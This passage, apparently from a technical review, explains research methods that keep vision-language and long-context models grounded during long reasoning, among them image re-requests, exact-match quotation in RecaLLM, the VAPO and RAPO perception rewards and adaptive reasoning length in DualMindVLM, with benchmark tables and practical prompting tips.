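where $R$ is the reward for the attempt that made the request, and $B$ is the average reward for the attempts that continued. If looking again leads to a right answer and one of two attempts without it also succeeds, the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the attempts without it both succeed, the gain is zero, and the model learns nothing in favor of asking.

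The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the trained model under three rules for requests.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained, requests blocked | Trained, fixed schedule | Trained, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 67.5 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 82.2 |
| CV-Bench-3D | 75.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| MuirBench | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| BLINK | 57.8 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| MM-Vet | 47.1 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 64.3 |

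On average, the trained model scored 6.2 points higher than the original even when it couldn't look again. Letting it request another look added 3.9 points more. Most of the improvement therefore came from training rather than from looking again, although a model trained from the start without such requests might score differently from one whose requests are blocked.

On V\*Bench, the model did worse with image requests on a fixed schedule than with none. Restoring faded evidence shouldn't hurt performance, so an image that arrives at the wrong moment may be a distraction. When the model decided for itself when to request an image, it did so sparingly. Its requests added an average of 16 visual tokens per question in a sample from V\*Bench. A close-up adds at least 32, so the model requested one on at most half of those questions.

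### Making the model quote

For long texts, Whitecross and Rahimi built RecaLLM to counter the "lost in thought" effect, in which models retrieve facts less well after reasoning. The model learns to open a quotation, called a recall span, whenever it needs something from the text. Inside the span, it can only write tokens that continue an exact match with its context. If $c$ is the context so far and $r_{1:k}$ are the $k$ tokens quoted so far, the allowed next tokens are

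$$\mathcal{A}(c, r_{1:k}) = \{v : c_{i:i+k-1} = r_{1:k} \text{ and } c_{i+k} = v \text{ for some } i\}.$$

The model can also write a marker that ends the quotation. Every other token gets a probability of zero.

Suppose a lease contains "Rent is due on the first. Notice is due on the tenth", and each word counts as one token. The model has quoted "Notice is due on the". For the next token, it gives "first" a probability of 60%, "fifteenth" 30%, "tenth" 8% and the end marker 2%. Only "tenth" follows those five words in the lease, so the rule removes "first" and "fifteenth" and rescales "tenth" to 80% and the end marker to 20%. Without the rule, the model would probably have misquoted the lease. If it had started the quotation at "is due on the" instead, the rule would have allowed both "first" and "tenth", and the model would probably have chosen "first", which is the wrong date for notice.

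The rule guarantees that a quotation is exact, but not that it is relevant. The searchable context also includes the model's own earlier text, so if the model wrote a wrong figure in its reasoning, it can quote that figure just as exactly as one from the document.

A separate reward teaches the model what to quote. Whitecross and Rahimi score the answer, $R_{\text{ans}}$, and the overlap between the quotations and the passages known to be relevant, $R_{\text{ret}}$. They combine these with a score for correct formatting:

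$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,(R_{\text{ans}} + R_{\text{ret}}) + 0.4\left[\sqrt{(R_{\text{ans}}+0.01)(R_{\text{ret}}+0.01)} - 0.01\right].$$

A well-formatted response with the right answer and the right quotations gets a reward of 1. A right answer without any relevant quotation gets only about 0.44, so the model gains much less from a lucky guess or a correct prior belief. The reward for overlap has a cap, and the model loses reward if it quotes too often, which discourages it from copying the whole document.

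After this training, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0% to 97.6% at looking up a value after a math problem in short contexts, and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones. The skill carried over to texts much longer than the training inputs, which were at most about 10,000 tokens. But this kind of lookup was one of the training tasks, so some of the gain comes from practice.

Results on separate tests better show how far the skill extends. On *RULER*, the average score rose from 81.8 to 92.8. On HELMET, another collection of long-text tasks, it rose from 37.4 to 53.5, with the largest gains where the model had to find or match exact information. Accurate quotation is only a small part of a good summary, and summaries benefited much less. Their score rose from 41.3 to 44.0 for the Qwen model and fell from 39.2 to 31.0 for a Llama model trained the same way.

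Whitecross and Rahimi also trained versions without the exact-match rule or without the reward for relevant quotations. The figures are averages over all context lengths.

| Version | Lookup after math | Questions needing one passage | Questions needing several passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.8 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| Without the exact-match rule | 72.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Without the reward for relevant quotations | 88.6 | 53.8 | 54.8 |

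Even without the rule, the trained model did far better at lookups than the original. The rule added another 21 points, which fits Whitecross and Rahimi's view that reasoning makes copying unreliable. But the gain could also reflect a problem with search. Once the model has quoted the key "2880,", only one row of the table can follow, so the rule helps the model find the row as well as copy it. On ordinary questions, where the exact wording matters less, the model did better without the rule.

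The model also has to remember to quote. At the longest inputs, the Llama version opened fewer quotations, and its accuracy fell with them.

### Rewarding use of the image

With images, researchers can reward a model for staying grounded without changing how it works afterwards. Tian and colleagues' method, VAPO, quizzes the model about the picture as it reasons. For each training image, GPT-5 writes short claims, half of them false, such as that a bus faces the camera. GPT-5 doesn't see the question, so the model's reasoning is unlikely to contain the answer to a claim. During training, VAPO cuts each chain at 20 random points and asks the model whether a claim is true. The score is

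$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the model judges claim $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the position of the check, and $T$ is the length of the chain. A check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The model receives this reward only if its final answer is right, so it can't earn it by looking carefully and neglecting the problem.

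These checks also provide evidence of drift. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the claims fell toward 50% as its reasoning went on. Its notes can't easily explain this, since the claims had nothing to do with the question. But a model that says yes to everything would also score 50%, so the fall could come partly from a growing tendency to agree. It could also come partly from confusion when a yes-or-no question interrupts a calculation. After training, accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout, though the training had included exactly this task.

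RAPO, the method in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, instead rewards text that depends on the image. Its target uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a red ball or a blue one. If the rest of the reasoning names the color, it carries one bit of information about the picture. If it only mentions "the ball", it carries none. RAPO aims to increase

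$$\Delta_t = I_{\pi}(V; Y_{\geq t} \mid \tilde{h}_t) - I_{p}(V; Y_{\geq t} \mid \tilde{h}_t).$$

Here $V$ is the image and $Y_{\geq t}$ is the text from step $t$ onward. The history $\tilde{h}_t$ is the earlier text with certain positions hidden, $p$ is the original model, and $\pi$ is the model with its behavior changed only at step $t$. The target therefore credits a step for making the rest of the reasoning, not just the next word, depend more on the image.

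Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so RAPO trains on a simpler comparison. It selects the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain what to write next, often words such as "examine", "reconsider" or "instead". At each one, it computes the model's probabilities for the next few tokens with the image and with the image hidden, and rewards a larger difference between the two.

When the comparison hid only the image, Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 40.4%, slightly less than with ordinary training. It did better than with ordinary training only when the comparison also hid the earlier selected tokens, which may already contain information from the image.

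The table shows average accuracy before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO), and with each added reward. The two methods were tested on different benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Before training | Ordinary training | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.3% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| VAPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
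| RAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9% | 38.4% | 41.0% |
| RAPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.6% | 53.4% | 55.1% |
| RAPO | Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.2% | 40.8% | 43.0% |
| RAPO | Qwen3-VL-2B, thinking version | 39.5% | 42.9% | 45.3% |
| RAPO | Gemma3-4B | 19.6% | 29.8% | 30.3% |

Both methods usually beat ordinary training by about 2 to 4 points, which supports the view that rewarding only final answers is part of the problem.

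It is less clear whether the rewards specifically prevent drift. When models were made to answer partway through their reasoning, the accuracy of Tian and colleagues' baseline fell at later points, while VAPO's kept rising. Replay also didn't improve models already trained with VAPO, as we would expect if both address the same problem.

But the rewards in VAPO and RAPO may mostly teach models to read pictures better at every stage of reasoning, rather than prevent drift. If VAPO mainly prevented drift, checks late in the chain should matter most, and long chains should benefit more than short ones. In a smaller training run, ordinary training scored 49.0%, compared with 51.8% when checks were confined to the first 60% of the chain and 52.4% when they were confined to the last 60%. In a separate test, increasing the number of checks from 1 to 20 added 4.8 points on questions with short reasoning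 and 4.5 on those with long reasoning. RAPO's advantage over ordinary training was also similar for long and short reasoning. It was 2.4 points for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-2B, which writes about 6,000 tokens, and 2.2 points for the standard version, which writes about 2,000.

In Tian and colleagues' test, training a model to raise the image's share of attention barely improved its score, which was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training and 56.0% for VAPO. This small gain is further evidence that the falling share is mostly a symptom.

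*Remember-R1* seems to point the other way, because two of its three added rewards depend on attention. One is

$$r = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the image's average shares of attention at the beginning and end of the response. If the share falls from 20% to 5%, the reward is 0.85. Longer text lowers the share automatically, so this reward may also favor shorter answers. Another reward goes to attention on the regions that matter for the question. The third goes to mentioning things visible in the image, with more credit for later mentions.

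Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 52.4% to 57.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 58.3% to 62.2% for the 7B version. Nearly half of the 7B model's gain came from one benchmark, MM-Vet. The gains also include the effect of rewarding right answers, which accounted for more than half of the improvement over the same 7B model in Tian and colleagues' work. The reward for mentioning visible things could also have produced much of the gain, so these results are compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding about attention.

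### Reasoning less

If long reasoning causes errors, the simplest remedy is to stop sooner. Tian and colleagues measured how many wrong answers would have been right if the model had stopped at a given earlier point. Stopping 20% of the way through would have corrected 4.5% of them, and stopping at 60% would have corrected 8.8%. For a model that gets 450 of 1,000 questions wrong, stopping at 60% would fix about 40. But it would also lose every answer that the model gets right only in the last 40% of its reasoning, and on hard problems that loss could easily exceed the gain.

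Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, found this drawback even on MMStar. With a budget of 100 tokens, two reasoning models did much worse than the model they were built from. They outperformed it only with budgets above about 250 tokens.

A model can instead vary how much it reasons from question to question. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each training question several times. They labeled a question for short thinking if the answers averaged under 100 tokens and for long thinking if they averaged over 200. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers and for producing the label that matched the question's. The trained model, DualMindVLM, starts each response with one of the two labels. The table compares it with its base model and with VL-Rethinker, a reasoning model built on the same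 base. Average response length in tokens is in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-Rethinker | DualMindVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2% (205) | 74.9% (268) | 75.6% (184) |
| MathVision | 25.1% (511) | 32.3% (566) | 30.2% (446) |
| MMStar | 63.9% (155) | 64.9% (231) | 65.3% (121) |
| MMBench | 83.0% (73) | 87.6% (201) | 88.3% (69) |
| ScienceQA | 84.0% (156) | 85.5% (205) | 87.2% (98) |
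| AI2D | 80.8% (145) | 82.4% (226) | 83.8% (104) |

DualMindVLM wrote less than VL-Rethinker on every benchmark and was slightly more accurate on five of the six. On MathVision, a set of competition problems and by far the hardest of the six, it was 2.1 points behind. The models had different training data, so shorter reasoning may not fully explain the differences in accuracy.

On MMStar, DualMindVLM wrote about half as much as VL-Rethinker and scored only 0.4 points higher. If the extra text had seriously weakened VL-Rethinker's perception, we would expect a larger gap, so most of that text was probably unnecessary rather than harmful.

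Lin and colleagues' labels reflect how much the base model usually writes rather than how much reasoning works best, so a question that the model tends to answer too quickly would get the short label. A better rule might compare accuracy in both modes on each training question, much as ReMAP compares looking again with continuing.

### Practical steps

Most users can't retrain a model or restrict which tokens it writes, but some of these results apply to ordinary prompts. When asking about a document, it makes sense to first request the relevant passages word for word, then an answer based on them. Du and colleagues' experiment supports this order, since Mistral did much better on math problems when it first recited the relevant information. RecaLLM's results support it less directly because they come from a model trained to quote. An ordinary model can misquote, but users can catch this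 by searching the document for each quotation.

Sometimes a model has to work out what to look for, as in the test where it solved a math problem before looking up an entry. The user could then start a new conversation containing only the document and ask for the entry that matches the result. This makes the task a direct lookup, which all the models in that test did better, although the test didn't try this fix.

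When a question depends on a small detail in a picture, showing the model a close-up is more promising than showing it the whole image again. Jiang and colleagues' results support giving the close-up at the start, if it shows the right region. To check a doubtful reading of a detail, a user could ask the model about that detail alone in a new conversation, without mentioning the earlier conclusion. None of the experiments above tests this, but it would keep the model from building on its own mistake.

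Turning reasoning off is rarely a good default, especially with commercial models, which mostly did better with it on. A user could run an important question at both low and high effort and compare the answers, though this check is also untested here. If the answers differ, the user should go back to the evidence rather than simply trust the longer response. Matching answers can still be wrong, because a model that misreads a chart at low effort may misread it at high effort too.

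Developers who build a product around documents can test more directly whether their model relies on those documents by changing one fact, such as the rent in a lease, and checking whether the answer changes. Xu and colleagues did this with scientific papers. Repeating the test at several effort settings would show whether the model drifts from the documents as it reasons for longer.
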